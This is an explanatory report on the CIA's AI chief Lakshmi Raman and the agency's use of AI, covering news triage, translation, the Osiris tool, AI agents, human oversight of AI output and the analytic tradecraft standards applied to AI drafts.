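# Lakshmi Raman and the CIA's use of artificial intelligence

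## Lakshmi Raman's post and the CIA's digital organisation

Lakshmi Raman is a computer scientist who joined the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) as a software developer in 2002 and became its head of artificial intelligence (AI) in November 2021. As chief AI officer, she coordinated the agency's use of AI and was responsible for its governance, meaning the rules on who may use which system, for what purpose and with what checks.

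Raman is one of the few CIA officials who have spoken publicly about the agency's AI. She has done so repeatedly, at industry conferences, in press interviews, at a university summit and on the CIA's own podcast. Much of what outsiders know about the agency's thinking on AI therefore comes from her, so it helps to know what post she held when she spoke.

### Career and titles

The most detailed list of her posts comes from a page that promotes a conference, GovCon Exec's *Lakshmi Raman Delivers Keynote for the POC's 5th Annual Artificial Intelligence Summit*. Raman took a first degree in biology at the University of Illinois in Urbana-Champaign, then a master's in computer science at the University of Chicago, which she finished in 2002. She went straight to the CIA and spent about five years writing applications and leading a team. Management followed from 2008. She became deputy chief of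 data science in January 2019, chief of data science in April 2020 and director of AI in November 2021. (Two of the date ranges overlap by most of a year, so the 2019 dates are a little shaky.)

The biography on Potomac Officers Club's *Lakshmi Raman* page gives no dates after 2002 but describes her work in more detail. She led software projects for the CIA and for the wider intelligence community, the 18 US organisations that do intelligence work. She also directed large programmes in data science, which uses statistics and software to find patterns in big collections of data, and in business analytics, which applies similar methods to running an organisation. She also worked to get the CIA and its partner agencies to share information. She therefore came to AI from building systems and managing data, and published accounts of her career don't mention the Directorate of Operations, which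 recruits spies.

Raman's title varies between sources. "Director of AI" is the most common version, and *The CIA's AI strategy* (Li, 2024) still used it in July 2024. The Potomac Officers Club lists her as "Director of Artificial Intelligence Innovation". By April 2025, Vanderbilt University's *Summit Speakers* listed her as "Director, Office of Artificial Intelligence".

The title "Chief AI officer" is used alongside all of these. It appears in Bennet's *CIA Artificial Intelligence Chief Lakshmi Raman Talks Leveraging Tech* (2024), which seems to draw on her interview with the broadcaster Federal News Network. The article is dated May 2024, but its web address suggests December 2023, which would make it the earliest use of the title. The first use with a firm date is from 28 March 2024, when the CIA introduced her as Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer on the page for its podcast episode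 *Spies Supercharged* (2024).

The two titles most likely refer to the same job. GovCIO Media & Research's *CIA Adds Fourth Pillar to AI Strategy, CAIO Says* uses them together, as "AI Director and Chief AI Officer". The word "office" in the 2025 version may mean that her group had become a formal unit by then, but no source gives a date for such a change.

It is uncertain whether Raman still held the post in late 2026. The last firmly dated report to mention her is from 14 April 2025, when The Washington Times (2025) called her the CIA's AI chief after a talk at Vanderbilt the previous Friday. The GovCIO report is undated but probably later, because in it Raman announces a fourth part of the AI strategy. At Vanderbilt she had described three, according to the university's own account, *AI is a strategic necessity in modern intelligence work, national security*. No announcement of her departure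 or of a successor has surfaced.

### The directorates and the Open Source Enterprise

The CIA divides its staff among directorates, which are broad professional branches. Until 2015 it had four. The Directorate of Operations collects secrets from human sources. The Directorate of Analysis interprets incomplete information and, according to the CIA's *Organization* page, writes reports and briefs the president and other senior officials. The Directorate of Science and Technology develops technical means of collection, and the Directorate of Support provides what the others need to work.

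On 1 October 2015 the agency opened its fifth directorate, the Directorate of Digital Innovation (DDI), which was the first new one since 1963, according to its announcement (CIA, 2015). Ten "mission centers" opened the same day, six for regions and four for subjects such as counterterrorism. A mission center brings together officers from several directorates to work on one problem, and it belongs to none of them. For example, an AI specialist might have a career in the DDI but work each day with analysts and case officers in the center for East Asia.

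The DDI began with three main parts, which FCW's *Inside the CIA's new Digital Directorate* (2015) listed as an open source center, a center for cyber threats and operations, and the agency's information technology. The CIA's *Intelligence in a Digital World* (2024) gave a longer list: IT, data, AI, cyber collection, cyber defence and open-source intelligence. It said the DDI was meant to integrate this work, which older offices had handled separately.

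Raman's office was very probably in the Directorate of Digital Innovation (DDI). The 2024 description lists AI among the directorate's responsibilities, and Raman appeared on the podcast with Juliane Gallina, who ran the DDI, but neither page states outright that Raman reported to Gallina. The same description lists the chief information officer, chief data officer and chief information security officer as members of a "Digital C-Suite" of senior officers inside the DDI, but does not mention a chief AI officer.

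The Open Source Enterprise, the modern form of that open source center, goes back much further than the DDI. Open-source intelligence comes from public or commercially available material such as news reports, broadcasts and social media. The office began in February 1941 as the Foreign Broadcast Monitoring Service, whose staff listened to radio stations including those of Nazi Germany, and it became part of the CIA after the war.

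The monitoring service's best-known moment came at the end of the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962. The Soviet government had agreed to remove its missiles from Cuba and feared that the diplomatic channel would be slow, so it broadcast the message in Russian on Radio Moscow. The service, working with British partners, picked up the broadcast, translated it and delivered it to the White House.

By 2024 the Open Source Enterprise was using AI to sort through the world's social media, which is too vast for people to read in full. It also led the intelligence community in open-source methods, so a tool that worked there could spread to other agencies, as the CIA's generative tool Osiris later did. Public material is also easier to use when trying out new software. Secrecy rules limit what the agency can do with commercial AI products, a problem that FedScoop's *An interview with the CIA's head of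 AI* raises, but they restrict the use of a newspaper article less than the use of a spy's report.

### What "AI" meant at the agency, and since when

Raman uses "AI" in her talks for two different kinds of software. The older kind classifies data. Engineers give a program many labelled examples, such as photographs with and without a truck, and the program adjusts itself until it can label new ones. Its output is a label or a score, such as "truck, 93% confidence". These programs can also pick out names in a text or flag movement in a video.

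Generative AI produces new material, mostly text or images. The relevant systems here are large language models. A developer trains such a model on an enormous amount of text by having it repeatedly predict the next fragment of a word and correcting it each time. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, so that it can summarise, translate, answer questions and draft. It can do this with documents that were not in its training data, which is why it appeals to an agency with more material than its staff can read. But a model trained to produce likely text can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one, and readers cannot tell the difference from the text alone, which is a serious weakness in intelligence work.

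Raman said in the interview summarised on Federal News Network's *Lakshmi Raman* page that this second kind took the intelligence community "by storm" in late 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT around the same time. Raman had already been director of AI for about a year before the boom made her job newsworthy.

Accounts of when the CIA started with AI differ by more than a decade. Digital Watch's *CIA's Lakshmi Raman on integrating AI with intelligence work* gives a date of around 2000, with language processing, computer vision and video analytics. Global Village Space's *The CIA's Director of AI Discusses the Agency's Use of AI* gives the same date and fields, and credits a TechCrunch interview with Raman. The two are so similar that they should probably count as one account. The other date, 2012, is for the agency's first data scientists, and GovCIO's report also places the start of CIA data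 science in the 2010s.

Both dates can be right, and neither concerns generative AI. The agency may have started using AI techniques around 2000 and begun hiring specialists in them in 2012. An organisation can use translation software or image recognition for years before it employs specialists to build models from its own data.

### The chief technology officer

For about three years, Raman shared the subject with Nand Mulchandani, a colleague who was better known outside government. The CIA's director, William Burns, appointed him as the agency's first chief technology officer in April 2022. Mulchandani had founded several software companies and had been acting director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The CIA (2022) said his job was to make sure the agency used the newest technology and to look ahead to what would come next. He spent most of his first year on a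 technology strategy for the whole CIA, according to the hosts of the agency's podcast, *The Langley Files*. He left in 2025.

On paper, Mulchandani covered all technology and Raman covered only AI. His main product was a strategy, while her office had an operational role. According to Vanderbilt University, it set up a shared platform for deploying AI models and a searchable catalogue of tools and datasets.

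The two jobs overlapped, most of all on generative AI. The Associated Press article *Ex-tech CEO who now manages AI for the CIA explains why* (Bajak, 2024) described Mulchandani as the manager of the agency's AI and the person "marshaling the tools". The Hoover Institution, where he went next, also credits him with driving the effort to bring AI into intelligence operations. The press coverage of 2024 alone could easily give the impression that the CIA had two heads of AI. Which of the two had the final say is not public.

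### The reorganisation of 2026

The DDI, where Raman had worked, became the Directorate of Mission Systems in 2026. John Ratcliffe, CIA director since January 2025, announced the change on 30 June in a speech at a conference of Amazon Web Services, the cloud computing company. The agency published the text as *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026). The new directorate concentrates on cybersecurity and "advanced data and infrastructure services". It has no open-source duties and no offensive cyber duties, meaning operations against other people's computers.

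The Center for Cyber Intelligence, until then part of the DDI, became a mission center. FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI* reported that it took over the offensive work. Ratcliffe called the cyber center a sword and the new directorate a shield. He also announced a "data sprint" to standardise data across the agency and make it easier to find. The same package included faster technology purchasing.

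Ratcliffe told the audience that this was more than "redrawn lines on an org chart". He had a point, because the change reverses part of the thinking of 2015, when the DDI brought cyber attack, cyber defence, open-source work and IT together on the theory that they would strengthen one another. The new plan removes two of the four so that the people who run the agency's networks and data can do only that. Ratcliffe did not say how well the earlier arrangement had worked.

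Ratcliffe also did not say where the open-source duties went after leaving the directorate or where the Office of Artificial Intelligence now sits, both of which bear on Raman's work. FedScoop's report does not include either detail. Ratcliffe talked about AI at length but did not mention the office or Raman. The office may well have stayed where it was, because the Directorate of Mission Systems kept the data and computing infrastructure that AI systems depend on, though this is a guess. It could equally have moved closer to the director, or its staff could have gone out to the mission centers.

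If the office stayed, it is now in a different directorate from the open-source officers who were among the first to use its kind of tool. Raman's descriptions of how AI reaches analysts predate the split, so some of their organisational detail is probably outdated.

### How much the public record can bear

Most of Raman's public remarks are recorded in short news reports of conference talks. A typical report is a few hundred words of paraphrase with a handful of quoted sentences. The publications are mostly trade press for companies that sell to the government, and some of the publishers also organise the events. GovCIO, for example, ran the workshop covered in its report on the fourth part of the strategy. Reporters covering their own publisher's event have little reason to press a guest on what went wrong.

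The page for Raman's 42-minute conversation with two hosts of the CIA's own podcast ends with a link to job openings and an invitation to companies with technology to offer. Recruiting staff and finding suppliers are respectable aims, but they give the agency a reason to look modern and emphasise its successes.

Secrecy is the bigger obstacle, because outsiders cannot look up how many officers use a given tool, how often it makes mistakes, or which projects the agency gave up. Raman's statement that a person must check an AI system's output is good evidence of the policy she was responsible for, but much weaker evidence of what analysts do when they are short of time.

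## What the CIA uses AI for

The CIA collects far more material than its staff can read, and most of the uses of AI that Raman has described address this problem. At a conference in Washington on 26 June 2024, she said that "content triage is a huge part of what we have to do", according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology. Triage means sorting material by relevance and urgency so that analysts read the most important items first. Her main example was the news that arrives every minute from around the world. The CIA is responsible for sorting this news because it manages open-source collection for the whole intelligence community.

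### Sorting the world's news

Raman said in the same talk that the software classifies news items and lets analysts search them with questions in ordinary language. Defense One's *The US intelligence community is embracing generative AI* also covered the talk. In her earlier interview with Federal News Network, Raman also mentioned clustering and summarising. The CIA has not published the design of its systems, but the usual methods for these tasks are well known.

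A classifier labels each article, social media post or transcript by country and topic and scores it for relevance, and the highest-scoring items go to the top of an analyst's queue. Clustering software converts each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts on similar subjects, and then groups the texts whose numbers are close. For example, forty reports of one explosion become a single entry, which a language model can condense into a paragraph.

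Each step can introduce errors. The classifier can discard something important. Clustering can merge reports of two explosions in the same city, or make a false story copied by forty websites look like forty confirmations. A summary can drop the word "allegedly" and present a claim as fact.

In an example with invented numbers, 100,000 items arrive and 1,000 of them are relevant to an analyst's subject. A filter catches 95% of the relevant items and wrongly passes 5% of the rest, so it passes 950 relevant items and 4,950 irrelevant ones (5% of 99,000). The analyst has 5,900 items to read instead of 100,000 but never sees the other 50 relevant ones.

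The reading load has fallen by 94%, but only about one in six of the remaining items is relevant, because irrelevant items were so much more common to begin with. Mulchandani, the former technology chief, described the task as finding "the needle in the needle stack".

Engineers can make such a filter stricter or looser, which reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The settings in this table are invented too.

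| Filter setting | Relevant items caught | Relevant items missed | Irrelevant items passed | Total to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: catches 85%, wrongly passes 1% | 850 | 150 | 990 | 1,840 |
| Medium: catches 95%, wrongly passes 5% | 950 | 50 | 4,950 | 5,900 |
| Loose: catches 99%, wrongly passes 15% | 990 | 10 | 14,850 | 15,840 |

Misses matter more in intelligence than in ordinary search. Someone looking up a recipe needs one good result and loses nothing if the search engine leaves out fifty others. An analyst often needs to know whether something has happened at all, and the only item that shows it may be among those left out. A reader can skip a wrongly passed item in a few seconds, but a miss goes uncorrected because nobody sees it. Checking the discards is slow. At the medium setting there are 94,100 of them, and an officer who read them at random would get through nearly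 1,900 for each missed item found.

Important events usually produce several reports, which helps a little. If there are three reports of an event and the filter's mistakes are independent, the chance that it misses all three is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a filter that doesn't recognise the name of a small town will probably miss every report that mentions it.

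A filter is also likely to miss some of the most important material, because it learns relevance from past examples, and a new weapon or an unknown group resembles those least. Raman told Federal News Network that she worried about model drift, a change in a model's performance over time, which she attributed to changes in the data it processes. She also cited data poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading material in a model's training data.

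*U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024) reports that older, non-generative software already alerted analysts outside working hours to developments that might matter, according to Linda Weissgold, who ran the Directorate of Analysis until 2023. The alert could not describe the event, because the description was classified, so analysts learned only that there was "something you need to come in and look at". A false alarm brings an analyst into the office at night for nothing, so the system's designers have a reason to set a higher threshold for alerts than for a daytime reading queue, although a higher threshold also misses more developments that matter.

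### Translation and transcription

Much of the incoming material is in foreign languages, and some of it is sound or video. Raman listed translation and transcription among the tools that help analysts filter their data. Defense One reports that the intelligence agencies have had such tools for more than a decade. In an interview carried by Fortune (2024), Mulchandani said the CIA processed "huge amounts of foreign language content", including video, with algorithms other than large language models.

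Speech recognition software usually transcribes a foreign news broadcast in its original language, and translation software then turns the transcript into English. The analyst can skim the translation in minutes instead of spending an hour watching the broadcast.

Dialects, background noise and proper names cause errors in transcription, and idioms and irony cause errors in translation. Losing a single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and the English usually reads smoothly even when it is wrong, so an analyst has little warning. Analysts who know the language can check the recording, but those who depend most on the translation can't.

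An error in one step can also cause errors in later ones. If the software garbles the name of a missile in the transcript, a later filter may discard the item as irrelevant. If transcription, translation and filtering each handled 95% of relevant items correctly (again an invented figure) and their errors were independent, about 86% of the relevant items would come through all three steps intact.

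### Osiris

Osiris is the CIA's generative AI tool for open-source material, which it shares with the rest of the intelligence community. Randy Nixon, then head of the Open Source Enterprise, described the plan in 2023. Popular Science's *The CIA is building its version of ChatGPT* reported that the tool would summarise public material with citations and answer follow-up questions. By May 2024, Bajak found, thousands of analysts across the 18 agencies were using it to get annotated summaries, and they could ask its chatbot for more detail. Mulchandani called it "an absolute home run".

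No newer figure for the number of Osiris users has appeared. "Thousands" is also imprecise, since it could include both daily users and people who tried it only once or twice.

Jennifer Ewbank, who ran the Directorate of Digital Innovation until early 2024, gives the clearest account of how the system works in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024). She says other AI systems first process the open-source material, then a large language model combines it, summarises it and answers questions through the chatbot. Tools of this type normally search the collection for relevant passages and give them to the model, which writes an answer that cites them.

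This design makes answers easier to check than those from a bare chatbot, but they can still be wrong or incomplete. A citation can lead to a real article that doesn't support the sentence. The search can also miss the best article, and the model then writes a confident-sounding answer from weaker ones. Anything the earlier filter discarded may never reach the model.

Ewbank stressed that Osiris, the CIA's best-known AI tool, "does not produce analytic products", meaning finished assessments of the sort that go to policymakers. In 2024, it helped specialists make sense of public material before anyone wrote such an assessment.

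Tools that work with public data can still be hacked. In November 2026, *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Straits Times, reported that hackers had broken into an open-source analysis system, affecting the CIA and at least two other agencies. The description would fit Osiris, but the article does not name the system. The paper's sources said classified material was not at risk, and it was unclear what the hackers had obtained. Commercial data can be revealing in bulk, and any record such a system kept of analysts' questions would show what interested them.

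### Help with searching, writing and arguing

Raman has also described generative AI as an aid to analysts' own thinking and writing. In June 2024 she listed search, writing assistance, brainstorming and help with counter-arguments. Defense One reported that analysts were using these in classified settings, though the article's wording covers US intelligence analysts in general. Five weeks earlier, Mulchandani had declined to tell Bajak whether the CIA used generative AI for anything major on classified networks.

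By April 2025 Raman was more specific. She said at Vanderbilt that there had been "a lot of work inside on our top secret fabric", meaning the agency's top secret computer systems (The Washington Times, 2025). The uses she named were summaries, search, ideas and counter-assumptions. She spoke separately of the open-source tool that all the agencies share. The CIA therefore had at least two sets of generative tools, which worked on different data.

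An analyst cannot use a tool that holds only public material to find out what a spy reported last week. A tool on a top secret system could search such reports as well as public material, which makes it more useful but its mistakes more serious. It also has to follow limits on who may read what, because a clearance does not entitle an officer to see every secret. Even an accurate summary would breach those limits if it included material from a restricted report in an answer to someone not allowed to read it.

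Analysts can search by typing a question and getting back a list of documents or a short answer. They can also give the AI notes or a rough draft to turn into smoother prose. Both uses risk producing statements that nobody can trace to a source. Juliane Gallina, Raman's superior at the time, said on the CIA's podcast in 2024 that analysts must always show the sources for their conclusions, so their AI tools have to do the same. She called this a broad challenge with models that generate new text.

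Requests for counter-arguments are different because the answers can be useful even if they are wrong. Suppose an analyst's draft argues that troops near a border are there for an exercise. She asks the model for the draft's assumptions, and it lists two, that the troops brought no field hospital and that they will leave by the end of the month. She can check both against the reporting, and a silly suggestion wastes only half a minute.

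Using a language model to raise objections to an analyst's argument may be the safest use on Raman's list, but the model tends to produce objections that are common in its training text. An analyst who has dealt with five common objections may feel that she has tested her argument when she has missed an unusual one. Weissgold thought the "killer app" would be war-gaming, a related exercise in which people play out how each side might act.

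### Help desks, forms and network security

At another Amazon Web Services conference, on 10 June 2025, Raman was asked which AI trend excited her most. She chose AI agents, which carry out a task in several steps, using databases and other software on a user's behalf. According to FedScoop's *The most exciting AI trend for the CIA?* (2025), she thought they could help with the agency's business tasks, such as help desk work and filling in forms.

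A help-desk agent might take a message from an officer who cannot log in, look up the account, find the cause and either fix it or explain what to do. If the agent makes a mistake, the officer stays locked out or, worse, an impostor gets in. A form-filling agent collects details from several databases and enters them in a form, which the officer reviews and submits. The likely failure is an out-of-date entry that the officer misses in a hurried review.

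Raman did not tie agents to intelligence missions, and FedScoop remarked on this. The Washington Times had reported two months earlier that she expected agents to be heavily involved in espionage. But the words it quoted were about "AI assistants" that help analysts get through reporting from thousands of sources, and an assistant of that kind need not take any action by itself. Her firm examples of agents all come from administration. (She did also mention using agents for "our cognitive aids", a phrase she left unexplained.)

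At the same conference she described two security uses, according to GovCIO's *CIA's Future Relies on Human-AI Collaboration, CAIO Says*. One was accreditation, in which security staff approve a computer system before the agency may use it. An AI tool for accreditation would typically compare a system's documents and settings with the list of required protections and flag the gaps. It could wrongly count a protection as in place if the documents describe it but nobody has switched it on.

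The CIA had good reason to want help with accreditation. In 2026, Ratcliffe said that before he took office, security assessments added at least nine months to purchases that could already take two years. The CIA has since promised a "streamlined IT authorization process" as part of a new purchasing framework.

Raman's other security example was network data. Cybersecurity analysts traditionally went through records of connections by hand and blocked suspicious IP addresses, the numbers that identify computers on a network. AI could sort the records and leave the bigger decisions to the analysts. Because hostile connections are rare, many alerts will be false, as with the news filter, and blocking a harmless address can interrupt a colleague's work.

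Raman wanted a person to judge the AI's output at the end, especially when the system was about to block something. Ewbank's account differs slightly, with AI "raising defenses at machine speed before bringing in human experts". There is a case for letting the AI act first, at least when a block is easy to undo, because an attack can do its damage in seconds.

Raman's examples hardly touch on spying itself. Ewbank writes that AI can help identify potential sources, which intelligence officers call targeting, and can piece together a possible recruit's habits from digital traces. She does not claim that CIA officers routinely use AI this way. An error could be serious, since an officer might try to recruit someone who reports the approach to the local security service.

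### The 300 projects and the AI coworkers

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, gave the fullest public update on 9 April 2026, in a speech to the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that works on AI and national security. He said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*.

The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* describes the 300 projects as tests, in areas that included data processing and translation. The total doesn't show how widely the agency uses AI, because a test could be a two-week trial by two people or a system for a whole directorate. In the published accounts, Ellis did not say how many of the projects had reached daily use or how many the agency had dropped.

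His main announcement was about "AI coworkers", assistants built into the software that analysts already use. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that they are planned for all analytic platforms within two years, by about spring 2028. The coworkers would sort material and flag trends for people to review, much as Raman had described. They would also "help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards".

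Key judgments are the main conclusions of an intelligence assessment, and busy readers may read nothing else. A system drafting them would propose a few sentences based on the underlying reports and the analyst's notes. Tradecraft standards are the rules that US intelligence analysis must meet on sourcing, uncertainty, alternatives and argument. Software can check some of this fairly mechanically, for example by finding a claim without a source or a forecast without a stated likelihood, but checking whether "likely" is the right word is much harder.

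Ellis said the system "won't do the thinking for our analysts", and Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* adds that people would remain in the process. That assurance is hard to reconcile with the first item on his list, because deciding what the evidence shows is a large part of an analyst's thinking. An analyst who starts from a fluent draft may correct its wording instead of asking whether she would have reached the same conclusion herself. Using the system to edit and check drafts carries less of this risk, because the analyst has already committed to a view.

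The plan also goes beyond what officials described in 2024, when Ewbank stressed that Osiris did not write analytic products. The AI coworkers Ellis described would help write them, and Ellis disclosed that the CIA had already used AI to generate an intelligence report.

### Evidence that the tools help

Raman said in June 2025 that the CIA had seen "measurable increases in productivity", GovCIO reported. Gary Novotny, a CIA programme manager, said in March 2024 that a generative tool was cutting the time analysts needed to run queries. Neither the officials nor the agency has published figures for these claims, and Defense One's account of Novotny's remarks doesn't say how much time the tool saved.

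In 2026, Ratcliffe said the CIA had made nearly 400 technology purchases in six months, which he said would once have taken several years. He credited less red tape and more delegation, so the figure is not evidence that AI helped.

The most impressive published result comes from the Defense Intelligence Agency, not the CIA. In 2019 an official there coordinated Sable Spear, a project in which the contractor Rhombus Power used AI, including generative AI, to analyze public data about Chinese fentanyl trafficking. Bajak reports that, compared with human analysis alone, the project found twice as many companies and 400% more people in illegal or suspicious trade. That is encouraging for triage of open-source material, but these are counts of what the system flagged, and a looser filter would also flag more. Without knowing how many of the extra names were right, an outsider cannot tell whether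 the system was better at detection or just less selective.

No accuracy test of a CIA tool has surfaced. The agency could publish useful results without revealing secrets, such as the share of relevant items that a triage filter catches in a sample people have already sorted, and the share of Osiris's sentences that the cited source supports. A fair productivity figure would also include the time spent checking. If a summary saves an analyst forty minutes of reading but takes her thirty minutes to verify, the net gain is ten minutes, and she may be tempted to skip the verification.

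## Human oversight of AI output and AI agents

Raman says that AI should augment CIA officers, not replace them, and that people make the decisions. She explained this most fully on the Amazon Web Services panel in June 2025. FedScoop quoted her as saying that humans are the ones "who are taking on the risk, who are deciding the intent". She said a person also decides how much oversight a system gets "and even whether to intervene, if possible".

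GovCIO reported the end of that sentence as "whether to continue", which describes a slightly different role. Deciding whether to continue means giving permission before the next step, while deciding whether to intervene means watching a system that is already running. The words "if possible", which appear only in FedScoop's version, imply that there may be no time or no means to step in.

Neither version promises that a person approves every output. Two months earlier, at Vanderbilt, Raman had said the agency understood "when it's important to have a human in the loop", according to The Washington Times. Her wording implies that it isn't always important. She was stricter about AI agents, wanting "a human at the crucial step" every time, even for help desks and forms. She didn't say how the agency decides which step is crucial.

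### In the loop, on the loop and after the fact

A human is "in the loop" when a person must review or approve an AI system's output before it takes effect. Raman gave the example of blocking a network connection. With a human in the loop, the software recommends a block, and the connection stays open until an analyst agrees.

People often use "human on the loop" for a system that acts unless someone stops it. Here the software blocks the connection at once, and an analyst who is watching can reverse the decision. In a third arrangement, the software blocks whatever it classifies as hostile, and an analyst reviews the log at the end of the week.

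If the analyst is at lunch, software that needs approval gives an attacker an extra hour, while a harmless colleague may lose an hour's work if the software acts by default. Checking afterwards prevents neither problem, though it can improve the settings for next time. For some work it is the only realistic choice, since nobody could approve every news item that a filter discards.

Raman's broader term, human-machine teaming, means dividing work between officers and AI while officers still make the judgments. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, takes teaming much further by proposing a real-time system in which collection, analysis and dissemination happen at the same time. Traditionally, a colleague reviews an analyst's finished draft before it goes out. If all three activities run together, there is no pause for that review unless the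 designers add one.

### Why Raman wants a person to judge the output

One reason is that a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software usually picks among the likelier words partly at random. Suppose a model is asked why troops have moved to a border, and it answers "exercise" 70% of the time and "invasion" 30% of the time (invented figures). Two analysts who ask separately will get conflicting answers 42% of the time.

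Engineers can make the software choose the most likely word every time. Both analysts would then probably read "exercise", and neither would learn that another word was nearly as likely. Asking the same question several times is an easy way to find unreliable answers, but five identical answers are only weak evidence of accuracy, because a model can repeat a mistake.

Raman also worried about the "black box". A large language model produces each word through arithmetic on billions of stored numbers, and an analyst can't find the reason for an answer by looking at any of them. If she asks the model for an explanation, it generates one the same way it generated the answer, so the explanation may be plausible without describing how the answer was produced. A reviewer therefore has to test the conclusion against the evidence, because she can't retrace the reasoning as she might with a colleague.

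Models can also drift without anyone noticing. Suppose an armed group changes its name and moves to another messaging app, but the filter still relies on patterns from the old ones. The software displays no error. If it used to catch 95% of relevant items and now catches 85%, its misses have tripled, but a reviewer who reads only what the filter passes can't tell. Officers have to periodically sort a fresh sample by hand and compare their results with the filter's.

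In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately corrupts the data used to train a model. The attacker might publish hundreds of pages repeating one false claim where a developer is likely to collect training text, so that the model learns to repeat it. An agency that reads the world's press is an obvious target because hostile governments control some of that press. Those governments can also make a search-based tool return false information without touching its training, by publishing a false story that the tool then retrieves.

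Raman told Federal News Network that, to counter poisoning, the CIA was monitoring models' outputs as well as their API endpoints, where other software sends requests. It was examining the outputs because endpoint monitoring can reveal an intruder or a strange burst of traffic, but not a biased answer to an authorised analyst's ordinary question.

Raman's last concern was legal and applies mainly to agents. An agent looking for a travel record may query three databases. The officer who assigned the task might have authority to use only two of them for that purpose, because the law restricts the data in the third to other uses. Raman said that such agents need extra compliance checks. Human review at the end comes too late, since the agent has already read the data, so either the database has to refuse the query or the agent has to request approval before running it.

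A reviewer also has to know which text AI produced. In December 2024, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the 18 agencies, signed a standard on how to cite public and commercial information, including AI-powered services, Federal News Network reported. The standard helps with sources, but it is less clear that it would cover a paragraph a model drafted from secret reports, since the AI is then closer to being the author than the source.

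### Can anyone check a summary of thousands of reports?

Suppose an AI system condenses 3,000 reports into 20 sentences, each citing two reports. A reviewer who spent three minutes on each report would need 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks, to read them all, so the summary would save no time. Reading only the 40 cited reports would take two hours and should expose invented facts, lost qualifications and citations that don't support their sentences.

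Checking the cited reports won't expose omissions. If 30 of the 3,000 reports contradict the summary and the model cited none of them, a reviewer who reads 50 uncited reports at random has about a 40% chance of finding at least one. To raise the chance to 95%, she would have to read about 285, which would take 14 hours. A targeted search for contrary evidence would be quicker, but if she uses the same tool, it may miss the same reports.

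Wayne McCool, a retired CIA executive, said at an April 2026 summit that the real measure of success for AI in analysis was scalability and completeness, according to *AI+Intelligence Summit*, a recap by the host, SCSP. Completeness is the hardest thing for a reviewer to check, because a reviewer can verify what is in a summary but can only sample what the model left out. McCool also wanted a human in the loop, with analysts free to experiment as long as unrefined output did not reach policymakers.

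Reviewers' limited attention also weakens oversight. Speakers at the same summit warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust machine output that sounds confident. More accurate AI could worsen the problem. For example, a reviewer might check 200 statements a day, ten of them wrong, and catch seven of the errors. If a new model cut the errors to one a day, she might go days without finding any, lose concentration, and catch only 30% of those that remain.

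In this invented case, uncaught errors still fall from three a day to 0.7. But the reviewer used to remove seven errors a day and now removes about one every three days. Her manager might reasonably wonder why the agency pays for the review, even though a single wrong statement could matter a great deal. The agency could test its reviewers by planting known errors in drafts and counting how many they find. No such figures from the CIA are publicly known.

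### What the tradecraft standards demand

Intelligence Community Directive 203, published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), already sets written quality standards for US intelligence analysis. McMahon (2024), in a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, traces the directive to a 2004 law that drew on the inquiries into the 11 September attacks and into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. This table applies each of the directive's nine tradecraft standards to a draft by an AI system.

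| Tradecraft standard | What a reviewer of an AI draft would have to find out |
|---|---|
| Describe the quality and credibility of sources | Does each cited report exist, and does it support the sentence? How good was the source's access? |
| Express and explain uncertainty | Does the evidence justify the word "likely", and does the draft explain the doubt? |
| Separate information from assumptions and judgments | Has the model presented an inference as something a source reported? |
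| Analyse alternatives | Are the rival explanations serious, or merely easy to dismiss? |
| Show relevance to the customer | Does the draft address the decision this reader faces? |
| Argue clearly and logically | Do the conclusions follow, and did contrary evidence make it into the draft? |
| Explain change or consistency | How does the judgment compare with earlier assessments, and what accounts for any change? |
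| Make accurate judgments | Is this the best judgment the available information allows, including reports the model never retrieved? |
| Use visual information where appropriate | Do the places and numbers on maps and charts match the sources? |

A reviewer can answer few of these questions from the draft alone. Most require reading the underlying reports, and the question about accuracy requires knowing the subject well enough to notice what is missing.

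The standard on uncertainty is the most precise. "Likely" means a probability of 55 to 80%, and "very likely" means 80 to 95%. An analyst may not combine a confidence level, such as "high confidence", with a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Software can easily enforce that rule. But a language model may write "likely" because the word is common in similar sentences, without estimating the probability at all. The reviewer then has to make the estimate herself, which is most of the work of writing the sentence.

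The directive also requires analysts to be aware of "their own assumptions and reasoning", which is difficult when the reasoning took place in a model that nobody can fully explain. ODNI's separate AI directive, *Artificial Intelligence*, does not resolve this difficulty. For analytic bias, it only refers readers to Directive 203.

AI could make some of this checking easier. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that finished reports usually leave out the alternatives an analyst considered and how she weighed her sources. AI tools could record each step in a log that others can search and audit. A log of the searches the software ran and the documents it opened would be very useful to a reviewer, and more trustworthy than a model's own explanation of its reasoning.

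Directive 203 also requires each agency to evaluate its analysis, which can happen long after publication. In February 2026, Ratcliffe ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 CIA products that he said had failed tradecraft standards and lacked political independence. A presidential advisory board had picked them from hundreds of reports covering a decade, according to CIA (2026). Stabile (2026), in *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, examined one of them, on women in white supremacist violence, found its analysis strong and called the retraction political. Policymakers had years to act on some of these reports before the order. Experts still disagree about whether the reports were bad, and reviewers of AI-written analysis will have the same disagreements.

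### Views from inside the profession

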